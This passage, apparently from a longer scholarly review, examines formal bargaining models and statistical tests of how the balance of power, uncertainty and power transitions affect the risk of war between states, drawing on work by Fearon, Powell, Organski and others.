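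Fearon accepts that such disagreements matter but asks why they last. Blainey had blamed national moods and wishful thinking, which are plausible but not rational causes. Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if each knows something the other does not. They could settle by sharing what they know, but a government may not believe what the other tells it. Japan, for example, had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it announced that its army was excellent, because a weak Japan would have said the same.

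This case only weakly supports the idea that parity is dangerous. Russia was by far the larger country, and the governments disagreed because its leaders took their superiority for granted. To conclude that parity causes war, we would also need evidence that governments know less about their prospects when they are nearly equal.

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argued that they do, using an ultimatum game in which one state makes a single demand and the other accepts it or fights. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, sets out a similar game in detail. A demands a share x without knowing p, the probability that A would win a war. B knows p, and fights if it expects more from war than the 1 − x that A has left it. This happens when p is below x − cB, where cB is B's loss from fighting. A larger demand gives A more if B accepts, but makes B more likely to fight.

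If A thinks that p could be anywhere in a range of width w, with all values equally likely, its best demand leads to war with probability

1 − (cA + cB)/w

When w is smaller than the combined costs of fighting, A makes a demand that B is sure to accept. A's uncertainty about p therefore leads to war only if it is large relative to those costs.

A calculation shows why w might be largest near parity. Suppose A knows the ratio of the two states' real strength only to within a factor of two, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. The last column assumes that the two states' combined costs of fighting are 0.1.

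| A's best estimate of its lead | Possible values of p | Width of the range | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.33 | 70% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.83 to 0.95 | 0.12 | 16% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.980 to 0.995 | 0.015 | 0 |

These are the risks of war in a confrontation where A makes one final demand, so they are far higher than the yearly risks in the statistical studies. The pattern also assumes that A's estimate of the power ratio has the same proportional error at every ratio. But small states that defy large ones often have hidden advantages, so the error may be larger when A's lead is large. If A's estimate of a ten-to-one lead could be wrong by a factor of ten, p could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.99, and the chance of war would be about 80 percent.

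An uncertain outcome is different from uncertainty about p. If two governments agree that each has an even chance of winning a war, they agree on p, and in this game they would settle.

Reed tested his argument with an unusual regression. An ordinary model allows the capability gap to raise or lower the expected chance of a dispute but assumes that the unexplained part is equally large for every pair. Reed let the size of the unexplained part vary with the capability gap too. In a model of this kind, the chance of a dispute is

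Φ(m/s)

Here m is a score based on the pair's characteristics, s measures how unpredictable the pair is, and Φ converts m/s into a probability using the bell curve. If m is −2.5 and s is 1, the chance of a dispute is 0.6 percent. If s rises to 1.25 with m unchanged, the chance rises to 2.3 percent, because more variation puts more cases at the extreme where disputes occur. Reed concluded that uncertainty is greatest near parity and that it makes militarized conflict more likely there.

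However, a regression measures what the researcher cannot predict, which is different from what governments do not know, though the two may be related. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular war starts is partly random. If leaders can reach a bargain that accounts for everything they both observe, the remaining wars should depend on things they could not observe, and researchers usually can't observe those either. But any cause of conflict missing from the model also makes conflict look less predictable. For example, if near-equal neighbours differ widely in how bitter their border disputes are, and the data do not record this, s would be high near parity even if every government were perfectly informed.

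A high s can also be hard to tell from a high m, since both raise the predicted number of disputes when disputes are rare. The evidence that separates them is indirect: borders, alliances and the other characteristics should predict disputes less well where s is high. Reed's result is therefore consistent with the uncertainty argument but doesn't directly confirm it.

Fey shows that the link between uncertainty and war is less simple than it seems. Reed had shown that a less variable estimate of p lowers the risk of war if its average stays the same, but real information usually changes the average too. Suppose A initially considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, and combined costs are 0.1. The chance of war is then 90 percent. A then fights a skirmish, which it wins with probability p. If A loses, it becomes less uncertain and lowers its demand, but the chance of war rises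 to 96 percent because A lowers its demand by less than its estimate of p falls. If A wins, the chance of war falls to about 82 percent. Averaged over both results, the information reduces the risk by only one percentage point.

Fearon's reading of diplomatic history is also evidence against the view that disagreements about strength are the main cause of war. If such disagreements were common, leaders should infer from a rival's stubbornness that it is militarily stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of how willing a rival is to fight.

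### Why greater strength may leave the risk unchanged

Uncertainty about willingness to fight has different implications for parity than uncertainty about p. Fey and Ramsay (2011) point out that Reed and Fearon analysed the same ultimatum game, but Reed made p uncertain and Fearon made the costs uncertain. In Fearon's version, both governments know p, but A does not know how much B minds the cost of a war. A seizes a share x of the territory, and B then either accepts the loss or fights to reverse it.

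B fights if cB is less than x − p. If every value of cB from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of war is simply x − p. Call this chance r. A gets p + r if B gives way and expects p − cA if B fights, so on average it expects

(1 − r)(p + r) + r(p − cA) = p + r − r² − r·cA

This is greatest when

r = (1 − cA)/2

The risk of war here does not depend on A's chance of winning. If cA is 0.2, A accepts a 40 percent chance of war whether it is weak or evenly matched with B. It demands 0.7 of the territory if its chance of winning is 30 percent, and 0.9 if its chance is 50 percent. As A grows stronger, B becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but A demands more, and the two effects cancel exactly.

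The result holds for many other distributions of costs, but only until A demands the whole territory, since it cannot demand more. In this example A reaches that limit when its chance of winning is 60 percent. Beyond that point the risk of war is 1 − p, which is 10 percent if A's chance of winning is 90 percent and 1 percent if it is 99 percent. A state with an overwhelming lead therefore takes what it wants and the weaker state almost never resists, much as Organski predicted. In the model, this outcome counts as peace. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 resembles it, because Ukrainian forces there withdrew without a battle.

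The two effects cancel only because a gain in A's prospects from war equals the loss in B's. That need not be true. Suppose each side can improve its chances by putting more effort into the war. Evenly matched states then have the strongest reasons to exert themselves, and they use up more of what they are fighting over. Let W be the combined value of a war to both sides after this extra effort but before the costs cA and cB. The best risk for A becomes

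r = (W − cA)/2

When effort is fixed, W is 1 at every balance of power. In a standard model of contests where each side chooses its effort, W is 0.5 between equals and about 0.83 if one side is ten times as effective. With cA at 0.2, the risk of war is 15 percent at parity but 32 percent if A is much weaker. Parity is then safer because a war between equals is especially ruinous, as balance-of-power writers might argue. But if A is ten times as effective as B, it again demands everything, and the risk falls below 1 percent.

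Risk aversion can also make the risk of war depend on the balance of power. If both governments are risk-averse, strengthening the side that does badly out of the peaceful settlement tends to make war less likely. For instance, suppose each government values a share of the territory at its square root, so that the first few acres matter most, and keep cA at 0.2. Raising A's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the risk of war from 19 to 9 percent, although A's demand rises from 50 to 63 percent of the territory. A now has less to lose from a war, which encourages it to demand more. But it also gains less by doing so, because an extra acre is worth less to A now that its share is bigger, and B, with less left, is readier to fight over it. In this example the second effect is larger. Strengthening a state that already gets most of the territory will often make war more likely.

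Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman instead found war least likely when power was uneven, using a model in which domestic politics fixes each state's demand. The stronger state doesn't ask for more as its lead grows, so its added strength only makes the weaker state readier to give in. Assuming fixed demands may suit a government committed to a particular border, but it leaves out the restraint that the balance-of-power school thinks equality places on demands.

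### When power and benefits diverge

In Fearon's game, A's demand does not depend on how much territory it already holds. Powell's model centres on that existing share. If q is A's share under the status quo, A is a *dissatisfied state* when p − cA is greater than q, meaning that it expects more from fighting than it has now. B is dissatisfied when 1 − p − cB is greater than 1 − q. They cannot both be dissatisfied, because fighting destroys value and so their expected payoffs from war add up to less than the whole territory.

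If each side knows the other's costs of fighting, there is no war. Suppose A has half the territory, an 80 percent chance of winning all of it, and costs equal to 10 percent of its value. A expects a war to leave it with the equivalent of 70 percent of the territory, so B gives up enough land to bring A's share to 70 percent. If neither state expects to gain by fighting, neither can credibly threaten war and the division of territory stays the same.

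War becomes possible when B does not know how much a war would cost A. Although the two states can exchange offers indefinitely, Powell shows that a dissatisfied A either accepts B's first offer or attacks. A counteroffer would prolong a status quo that A likes less than war, and B would concede nothing in response because it would conclude that A was satisfied after all.

Powell works out the risk for states that are neutral about gambling and whose costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Assume that A is the stronger state relative to its share, and let d = p − q. If B offers A a share x, A attacks when cA is less than p − x, which is therefore the chance of war. Calling that chance r again, B expects

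(1 − p) + r − r² − r·cB

The best r for B is (1 − cB)/2, the same gamble that A took in Fearon's game. But here the status quo limits r, because offering A less than it already has gains B nothing. The lowest useful offer is therefore q, so r cannot exceed d.

B therefore behaves in one of two ways, depending on its own costs. If cB is below 1 − 2d, B concedes nothing and the risk of war is d. If cB is higher, B makes a concession and the risk is (1 − cB)/2, which falls from d to zero as cB rises to 1. When d is no more than one half, a fraction 1 − 2d of possible Bs concede nothing, and the remaining 2d run an average risk of d/2. The overall chance of war is

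d(1 − 2d) + 2d × d/2 = d − d²

When d is greater than one half, every possible B makes some concession, and the average risk is 1/4. The same reasoning applies with the states reversed, so the chance of war is |p − q| − |p − q|² when |p − q| is at most one half, and 1/4 when it is larger.

The table applies the formula to two territories, one divided evenly and one of which A holds nine tenths.

| A's chance of winning (p) | Chance of war if q = 0.5 | Chance of war if q = 0.9 |
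|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

If the territory is evenly divided, parity is safe and preponderance is dangerous, as the balance-of-power school expects. If A already holds nine tenths, parity is dangerous and a nine-to-one advantage is safe. A researcher who compared pairs of states without knowing q could find either pattern, or none, depending on how the territories in the sample were divided. Powell suggests this may be why earlier studies reached conflicting results. It may also help explain why the effect of relative power is so small in the data. Capability ratios rarely change much, as Gibler found, so many unequal pairs have had decades to reach a division that reflects their unequal strength.

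The ceiling and the exact curve depend heavily on the assumed costs, so neither should be read as a forecast. The assumed average cost, half of everything at stake, is very high. If costs ranged only from 0 to 0.5, the risk would reach the same ceiling of 1/4 at a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.5. If they ranged from 0.1 to 1, the ceiling would be about 0.15, and there would be no risk until the gap exceeded 0.1. If they ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, B would always concede enough to avoid war.

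Powell proves more generally that war is least likely when p equals q, whatever the distribution of costs, provided that both states are risk-neutral or risk-averse. The result also holds if a state's costs fall as it grows stronger, although the shape of the curve away from p = q may then change. Both governments know p, so the model is a counterexample to Blainey's view that war requires a disagreement about relative strength.

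Powell's and Fearon's models differ most for very strong states. Averaged over the same range of costs, the chance of war when A's chance of winning is 0.9 is 9 percent in Fearon's game and 24 percent in Powell's when the status quo is even. War is less likely in Fearon's game because the strong state takes the territory and the weak one has to decide whether to fight a nearly hopeless war. In Powell's, the weak state decides how much to concede and may gamble that the strong one won't bother to fight. Both situations occur. Finland was in the position of Powell's weak state in 1939, when it refused the Soviet Union's request for some small islands near Leningrad and the Soviet Union attacked.

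The Finnish case also shows a limit of Powell's model, which assumes that concessions don't affect the balance of power. According to Fearon, Finland refused largely because it expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. In separate work, Fearon models concessions that do affect later bargaining power. If the military odds aren't very sensitive to territory, a series of concessions leads to a stable division from almost any starting point. If a little territory changes the odds a great deal, the weaker state loses nearly everything over time. A weak state may therefore disappear gradually without a war, and conflict data would show this as many years of peace under preponderance.

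### Tests of the mismatch

Testing Powell's argument requires measuring each state's benefits as well as its power. William Reed, David Clark, Timothy Nordstrom and Wonjae Hwang attempted this in 2008, combining the usual capability ratio with a measure of how each pair of states shared the benefits of the status quo. Powell's model predicts the greatest danger when a state with few benefits is much stronger than the other, but their results did not consistently show this. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with their own measure of expected dispute outcomes and found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power.

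The new measure suits the theory better because p is the probability of winning. The reversal is therefore good evidence for Powell, and it suggests that a poor measure of power can hide a mismatch between power and benefits. The support is incomplete because the test finds that risk is highest when a strong state has few benefits, but doesn't establish the more general part of Powell's result, that risk is lowest when power and benefits match. The revised test also keeps the original measure of benefits, including any faults in it.

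Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, reached a similar prediction with a different model. They distinguish military power, corresponding to p, which determines who would win a war, from political power, corresponding to q, which determines who gets what in peacetime. In the simplest version of their model, both states know the cost of a war, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but existing institutions fix the division and the states cannot renegotiate it. A attacks if p − q is greater than the cost, so the chance of war is p − q. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, that is 40 percent, compared with 24 percent in Powell's model, where B can try to buy A off.

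In a longer version with two periods, the first war may be indecisive and only shift both kinds of power towards the winner. A partial victory can then leave a state more dissatisfied relative to its strength than it was before. Suppose A has 60 percent of the military power but only 10 percent of the political power, a mismatch of 0.5. Military power would shift more because it is more evenly balanced. With moderate shifts, a victory would raise A's military share to 80 percent and its political share to only 15 percent, widening the mismatch to 0.65. A defeat would narrow it to 0.35. A is more likely to win than lose, so the mismatch should grow on average, and with it the chance of a second war.

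A matched pair is also not necessarily safe if states look ahead, because the stronger state may fight to improve its future share even if its present share reflects its strength. With the same moderate shifts and a first war that is certain to be indecisive, the chance of war is zero if A has half of both kinds of power, 12.5 percent if it has 75 percent of both, 8 percent at 90 percent and 1 percent at 99 percent. The danger is greatest at an intermediate lead because a state that already has nearly everything has little left to win.

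The argument does not depend on fixed institutions. When Herrera and colleagues let the states bargain in each period, war never occurs in the last period but can still occur in the first, because the states cannot make a binding agreement about how they will use power gained through war. There is no risk of war when military and political power are both evenly divided, and the risk grows as a state gains military strength or loses political power.

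They then examined 325 pairs of neighbouring states from 1960 to 2011. They measured a state's military power by its share of the pair's troops and its political power by its share of the pair's GDP. The mismatch is the difference between the two shares. In four regressions with different control variables, going from no mismatch to the largest possible one multiplied the odds that a conflict would begin by between 8 and 12. No real pair could change that much. A mismatch of 0.2, such as 60 percent of the troops and 40 percent of the GDP, raises the odds by between 50 and 65 percent. This is much more than the effect of a tenfold capability ratio in most studies, but it applies to all militarized disputes, not only wars.

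GDP is a strange measure of political power, because many researchers use it to measure power in general, and a large economy does not mean that a state has got its way over a border. North Korea has about twice as many troops as South Korea and a tiny fraction of its GDP, so by this measure the pair has an enormous mismatch between military and political power. But North Korea has so many soldiers largely because of its conflict with the South. Where hostility leads a poor country to build a large army, the mismatch is a result of the conflict rather than its cause. Herrera and colleagues claim only a correlation. None of their sets of controls includes the military balance, so the test can't show whether the mismatch predicts disputes better than parity or preponderance does.

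### Measuring the status quo

The main obstacle to a better test is that no one records q, the value a government places on its present position, on the same scale as what it could win or lose in a war. In a dispute over land, a researcher could start with the area each side holds. But a populated valley is worth more than an equal area of glacier, and the two governments may disagree about how much more. In disputes over influence, ideology or trade rules, there is no area to measure.

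Powell considered using Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's measure of satisfaction and found that, for risk-neutral states, it amounts to setting q at one half for every pair. Using it would mean assuming that every status quo is evenly divided, and the model would then predict that parity is always safest, whatever the real divisions were.

Lake and Wan note that analysts often identified "greedy" states only in retrospect and from the victors' point of view. A measure of dissatisfaction based on a state's behavior in this way would predict war very well but wouldn't explain it, because the war itself would be the evidence of dissatisfaction.

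A more promising approach follows from Robert Gilpin's account of wars over leadership of the international system, which Powell's result echoes. Gilpin argued that the winner of one great war imposes a division of benefits, and that the next war comes when the distribution of power no longer matches that division. A researcher could assume that the last major settlement between two states roughly matched their relative power at the time, and measure how far their relative power has shifted since. A stable ten-to-one lead would then count as a small mismatch, and a recent shift from a three-to-one lead to parity would count as a larger one. The measure would overstate the danger for states that have quietly renegotiated their terms as their relative power changed, and it would miss settlements that never matched relative power in the first place.

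## Power-transition theory and its tests

Organski built a theory on such shifts more than twenty years before Gilpin did. In *World Politics* (1958), he argued that a great war is most likely when a rising state catches up with the leading one and is dissatisfied with the international order the leader established. Parity leads to war in his theory only if the challenger is also dissatisfied, though other writers often cite him simply as a believer in preponderance. Researchers have tested the parity condition far more often than the dissatisfaction condition.

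### The leader and the challenger

Organski pictured states as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, the great powers just below it and weaker states further down. Britain once held the top position, and the United States held it when he wrote. The dominant state and its friends set the rules of the international order and take most of its benefits. States that become powerful later had, in his words, "no share in the creation of the international order", and the leader usually offers them less than they think their strength deserves. Many weak states are dissatisfied too but can do little about it, so the danger comes from a dissatisfied state that is nearly as strong as the leader.

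States catch up because they industrialise at different times. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1980) contrast this with balance-of-power theory, in which a state's own resources hardly change and it gains strength mainly through alliances. They treat population as the basis of a country's potential power. How much of that potential the country realises depends on its economic productivity and on how well its government can extract resources from its people.

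Suppose a challenger has half the leader's GDP and grows by 6 percent a year while the leader grows by 2 percent. After 12 years it reaches 80 percent of the leader's size, the point where later researchers in this tradition usually say parity begins. It overtakes the leader after 18 years, and after 24 the old leader has fallen below 80 percent of the challenger's size. Parity therefore lasts about 12 years. If the challenger grew by only 3 percent a year, parity would last about 46 years.

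A slow transition leaves many more years in which a war could start, while a fast one gives both governments less time to adjust. Fogg (2009), in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, a thesis with more than 571,000 observations from 1821 to 2001, found that faster transitions were associated with a higher probability of war. This is some evidence that fast transitions are more dangerous, but sudden changes in CINC scores mostly happen during or after wars, so the wars may have caused the fast transitions.

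The pairwise studies of parity are a weak test of Organski's theory because most of them ignore dissatisfaction. If a dissatisfied challenger at parity were five times as likely to go to war as any other state, but one in five pairs at parity included such a challenger, a study of parity alone would find that it raised the risk of war by a factor of only 1.8. Most of the pairs in those studies are also far from the top of the international power hierarchy, where Organski expected the effect.

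### Ten overtakings and five wars

Organski and Kugler used gross national product to measure power and counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger's. They looked at the largest wars between great powers since 1860, dividing the time into periods of roughly twenty years. They found a significant relation between overtaking and war only among the *contenders*, the few states strong enough to compete for the leading position, and not among the major powers as a whole.

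| Contenders' relative power | Pairs | Pairs at war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, with no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, with one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

Contenders went to war only when one was overtaking the other, and they did so in five of the ten pairs where that happened. If the five wars had been distributed at random among all twenty pairs, the chance of all five occurring in those ten would have been less than 2 percent.

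That calculation treats the five pairs as separate events, but the table counts a world war once for each pair of contenders on opposite sides. If the five pairs came from only two wars, and each war were equally likely to fall in the top or bottom half of the table, there would be a one-in-four chance that both fell in the bottom half. The table is also too small to show that equality without overtaking is safe, because six peaceful pairs are compatible with a true risk of war of nearly 40 percent per period. At most, the table shows that overtaking may be dangerous for the most powerful states and that it often happens without a war.

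### A larger test among the great powers

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, had serious objections to this procedure. They repeated the test with a different capability index, compiled by Charles Doran and Wes Parsons, and found that overtaking was related to war among all major powers. The full figures are in their 1992 article, *Escalation to world war*. They divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of about twenty years, so that the timing of wars would not influence the periods' boundaries, and classified every pair of major powers in each period. They counted a pair as equal if the two powers' capability shares differed by 20 percent or less.

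| Relative power | War, all major powers | War, strongest three or four |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, with no overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| One overtakes the other | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Overtaking doubles the rate of war, but equality without overtaking does not change it. This is a problem for both the preponderance school and its critics. If the pattern is real, two states that have been equal for decades are no more likely to fight than a strong and a weak one, and studies that use only the current ratio are measuring the wrong thing. The pattern also fits Gibler's finding that pairs of states that had moved closer to parity had more disputes than pairs that had not moved.

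The 119 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of the 33 pairs at war come from the same wars. By Siverson and Ward's count, there have been only about ten wars with a major power on each side since 1816. Even if every pair were independent, the increase in risk from overtaking could be anywhere from 3 to 45 percentage points. Because they are not, the true margin of error is wider.

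Some of the overtakings are also artificial, because Houweling and Siccama count a state that joins the list of major powers as having overtaken any existing member with a lower score. China joined the list in 1950 and was fighting American and British troops in Korea within months. All three countries therefore count as having been in both a transition and a war in that period, although Chinese industry overtaking American industry is not a plausible explanation for the Korean War.

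The twenty-year periods cause a different problem, because a war and an overtaking in the same period can come in either order. France and Germany, for instance, were involved in a transition and a war between 1856 and 1875. But Prussia created the German Empire by winning wars in 1866 and 1870–71, so the transition was partly a result of the fighting. Houweling and Siccama acknowledge that their design is "rather primitive" in its treatment of time and that no theory specifies how quickly a war should follow a transition.

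They compare it with Doran's explanation, in which the danger comes at turning points in a state's own share of world capability, such as a peak or a slowdown in its growth. Among the strongest powers, war followed in 11 of 20 cases with such a point and in none of the 16 without one. On these figures, turning points predict war slightly better than overtaking does. However, a peak is much easier to identify decades later than at the time.

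### Allies, and the choice of measure

Organski thought internal growth mattered far more than alliances. Woosang Kim questioned this in a series of studies between 1989 and 1992. He measured each great power's strength as its own capability plus the support it could expect from others. For example, if a rising state has 70 percent of the leader's strength and a friendly power with 60 percent would contribute half of its own, the rising state's side is equal to the leader alone. Kim found war was more likely when the two sides, measured this way, were about equal.

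This is a reasonable correction, but it moves the theory closer to the balance-of-power view that alliances are an important part of power. Kim also found the pattern among great powers as far back as the seventeenth century. That is good evidence for a link between parity and war among great powers, but it counts against the rest of Organski's account, since differences in economic growth seldom caused one state to overtake another before the Industrial Revolution.

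Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), add that a declining state will often look for allies, so the rising state may not reach real parity until after it has passed its rival in domestic resources. In their formal model, overtaking has no special importance. A predictable shift should affect a rising state's demands in the same way whether it takes the state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's strength.

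The choice of capability measure also matters. In 1997, Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park repeated Houweling and Siccama's analysis with CINC scores and with GDP, and varied the list of major powers. They found substantial support for the theory, but its strength depended on both choices. The United States overtook Britain in the early 1870s by GDP but in the late 1890s by CINC, so the measure determines which twenty-year period the transition falls into. China overtook the United States in the 1990s by CINC but has not yet done so by GDP at market exchange rates.

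*The Deficiency Disparity* (2023), an article in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, criticises the theory for leaving out readiness and the ability to project power. Its cases include the Russo-Japanese War and the current war in Ukraine. The article mainly covers how wars go once they have started, though governments try to estimate that beforehand.

### Rivals and regional leaders

Tests limited to great powers will always have few wars to study. An alternative is to study pairs of states of any size that already have a serious quarrel. Geller's *Power Differentials and War in Rival Dyads* (1993) examines 456 militarized disputes between 1816 and 1986 among enduring rivals, pairs of states with a long history of repeated disputes. Geller compared static conditions, such as parity in a given year, with dynamic ones, such as a shift towards parity. War was about twice as likely under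 parity or a shift towards it as under preponderance.

Geller's sample leaves out pairs like the United States and Botswana, because rivals by definition have something to fight about. His result conflicts with Houweling and Siccama's finding that static equality does not make war more likely. Both could be right, because the samples differ and most of Geller's rivals were never contenders for world leadership. But a pair becomes an enduring rivalry only if neither side settles the matter early, which weakens his design. Where one state was much stronger, the weaker one may have given in before the pair had enough disputes to qualify, so the unequal rivals in the sample are probably unusually stubborn.

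Lemke and Werner's *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996) extends the theory from the global hierarchy of states to smaller local ones, which provides more cases to test. Each local hierarchy has a leader, and a challenger may want to change local arrangements, such as who controls a river or a disputed province. Their tests covered the major powers and a set of South American states. War became significantly more likely when a challenger reached parity and was also building up its forces faster than the leader, the combination Organski had described.

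To draw these regional hierarchies, the researchers used the loss-of-strength gradient, adjusted for terrain and the travel speeds of the time, some of which came from missionaries' records. States whose reach overlapped belonged to the same hierarchy. Lemke extended the method to most of the developing world in *Regions of War and Peace* (2002). Parity and dissatisfaction were again associated with war, although African states fought each other less than the results for the great powers would suggest.

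The boundaries between regions are a weak point. Lemke put China and India in separate hierarchies because the Himalayas lie between them, so the theory does not cover their 1962 war. Fogg proposes replacing the boundaries with a continuous score for how much each pair of states can affect each other, and reports that this improves the model. *Power, Parity, and Place*, the newest quantitative work on relative power, appeared in print in April 2026 and applies the same idea to individual locations. It is more relevant to Organski's condition of parity than to his condition of dissatisfaction.

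### Measuring dissatisfaction

Governments rarely say that they want to overturn the international order, so researchers look for signs of it in their behaviour. One common measure compares two states' alliance commitments to all other states, using a rank correlation called tau-b that runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. A rising state with the same allies as the leader is presumably content with the leader's order, while one with quite different allies may not be.

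However, governments choose allies with their likely enemies in mind. Germany and Britain were in opposing camps by 1914, so the index scores Germany as dissatisfied. But the camps existed largely because the powers already feared a war, and a measure that reflects this fear will predict war whether or not Germany objected to the rules of the international order. The index also gives little information about a state that makes few alliances, as the United States did throughout the nineteenth century.

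Lemke and Werner's measure of dissatisfaction, an unusually rapid military build-up, has the same fault in a more serious form, because a government that expects to fight soon will arm first. The measure would correctly rank Hitler's Germany as highly dissatisfied, but rearmament was part of the preparation for the war that the measure is supposed to explain. A state may also arm because it fears an attack. Comparing the challenger's build-up with the leader's helps somewhat, since it shows which state is arming faster, but fear can also make a state arm faster.

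In studies that use CINC, a military build-up can count twice, both as a sign that the challenger is dissatisfied and as a move toward parity. Suppose the leader has a score of 0.10 and the challenger 0.07. If the challenger's share of world military spending rises from 0.05 to 0.11, its score rises to 0.08, and if the leader's score hardly changes, the challenger reaches the 80 percent threshold for parity.

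These measures still have some use for forecasting, because a rapid build-up by a near-equal is a bad sign whatever the reason, but they are poor evidence that resentment of the international order causes war. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), Levy reviews a book by the political scientist Steve Chan and notes that each proposed measure, including one based on government borrowing costs, has met substantial objections. He considers Susan Sample's 2018 measure more promising because it includes a state's wealth as well as its power, which is further removed from preparations for war.

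Chan also objects that the theory assumes the leading state is satisfied because it made the rules. He argues that the United States has often tried to change the international order while dominant, and that China mostly has not. Levy agrees that researchers should measure the leader's satisfaction instead of assuming it. If a dominant state can be dissatisfied too, peace under preponderance depends on the leader's aims as well as its strength.

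### Transitions without war

The best-known peaceful transition was between Britain and the United States at the end of the nineteenth century. Chan treats it as evidence against the theory. Levy replies that it refutes only the cruder claim that transitions in general lead to war. Organski expected war only from a dissatisfied challenger, and the United States plausibly accepted the liberal order that Britain had built and "only wanted a bigger piece of the pie".

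This defence works under Organski's definition of satisfaction, but it depends heavily on it. In Powell's bargaining model, a state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than go without a bigger share, whatever it thinks of the rules. Britain gave way to the United States over the Venezuelan boundary, the Panama canal and the Alaskan border between 1895 and 1903, so the peace may have depended on British concessions as much as on American satisfaction. A historian who knows there was no war can too easily conclude that the challenger must have been satisfied.

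Houweling and Siccama list 20 cases in which one of the strongest states was involved in a power transition during a given period. In 14 of them, that state fought another top-ranking power, compared with two of the eight cases in which the state was not involved in a transition. They give separate explanations for the six peaceful transitions. Russia and France after 1815 were allies, three states after 1966 had nuclear weapons, and Russia after 1856 had just finished a war and had unrest at home. Each explanation is believable, but a researcher who can choose a new explanation for each case can make any peaceful transition fit the theory. The appeal to nuclear deterrence also contradicts Organski and Kugler, who argued in *The War Ledger* that nuclear weapons had not changed how transitions work.

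The political scientist Graham Allison popularized power transitions under the name "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian's remark that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. Allison counts 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and finds that 12 of them (75 percent) ended in war, compared with 46 percent in Houweling and Siccama's data. The two figures are hard to compare because Allison chose his cases individually, and historians are more likely to notice a rivalry that led to a great war than one that did not.

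His peaceful cases can still help explain why governments hold back. According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, Portugal and Spain divided the newly discovered lands by treaty in 1494 partly because neither could easily afford another war. Both monarchs also feared that excommunication would damage their legitimacy at home, a restraint that no index of capability would measure.

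### Whether transitions cause wars or result from them

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject nearly every part of the theory on historical grounds. They find that no state has dominated Europe or the world long enough to arrange the international order at the other great powers' expense, so there was usually no leader of the kind Organski described. They also find that transitions have been rare and mostly peaceful, and have seldom resulted from different rates of economic growth. When a rising and a dominant power did fight, neither was mainly trying to defend or revise the international order.

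The theory is compatible with most transitions having been peaceful. Fourteen of Houweling and Siccama's 26 overtaking pairs also stayed at peace, yet the 26 as a group still went to war at twice the rate of other pairs. A defender could answer the point about dominance with Lemke's regional hierarchies, where a local leader needs much less power. The claim about motives is harder to answer. If great powers at parity fight over a border or an ally rather than the order as a whole, Organski's explanation for the correlation between parity and war is wrong, even though the correlation itself may still hold.

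Lebow and Valentino's most damaging claim is that power transitions more often result from wars than cause them. *The War Ledger* contains evidence against this. Organski and Kugler found that, within two decades of a major war, the losers had made up their losses and all the combatants were about where they would have been without the war. They called this recovery the phoenix factor. If they are right, defeat changes the ranking of powers only temporarily, and long-run growth decides who overtakes whom.

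Both can be partly true, because a war can change a country's borders as well as its output. Germany and Japan recovered their prosperity after 1945, but Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918 and never recovered. The disagreement affects the statistical tests because a defeated power might fall behind and not catch up within a twenty-year period, so the data would include an overtaking that the war had caused.

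Kim and Morrow doubt, on theoretical grounds, the link between power transitions and great wars. If a rising state's demands grow with its power, the leader should make concessions along the way, so grievances should never build up enough to cause a catastrophe. A government that expected a long and bloody war would also have good reason to avoid it. Kim and Morrow point out that the Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with an Austrian attack on Serbia, and the Second with a war between Germany and Poland. In their view, transitions cause small wars, some of which grow when other powers join in.

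Houweling and Siccama reach a similar position from their data. They suggest that a war between two powers spreads when capability is so evenly divided that nobody can stop it. In 1875, Britain and Russia together warned Germany against further expansion at France's expense, and there was no war. In 1914, Britain waited to see what would happen, when its share of great-power capability was the lowest since 1816. Its share was even lower in 1939. With only two world wars as evidence, this is more an interpretation than a finding, but it agrees with Wayman's result that evenly spread capability is associated with larger wars, not more frequent ones.

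### Who attacks, and when

The theory's supporters have changed their view of when war begins. Organski first said that the challenger attacks before it catches up. In 1980, he and Kugler concluded from their data that it attacks after overtaking. By 2000, Ronald Tammen, Kugler and others were reporting that the probability of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it.

A challenger that attacked early would probably lose, and its odds would improve if it waited. Organski called such an attack foolish. Attacking after the overtaking makes more military sense, but the challenger, now the strongest state, may be able to get what it wants without a war. Powell's model does not single out the moment of overtaking either, and it implies that a leading state that adjusts its share of the benefits along the way could pass through parity without war.

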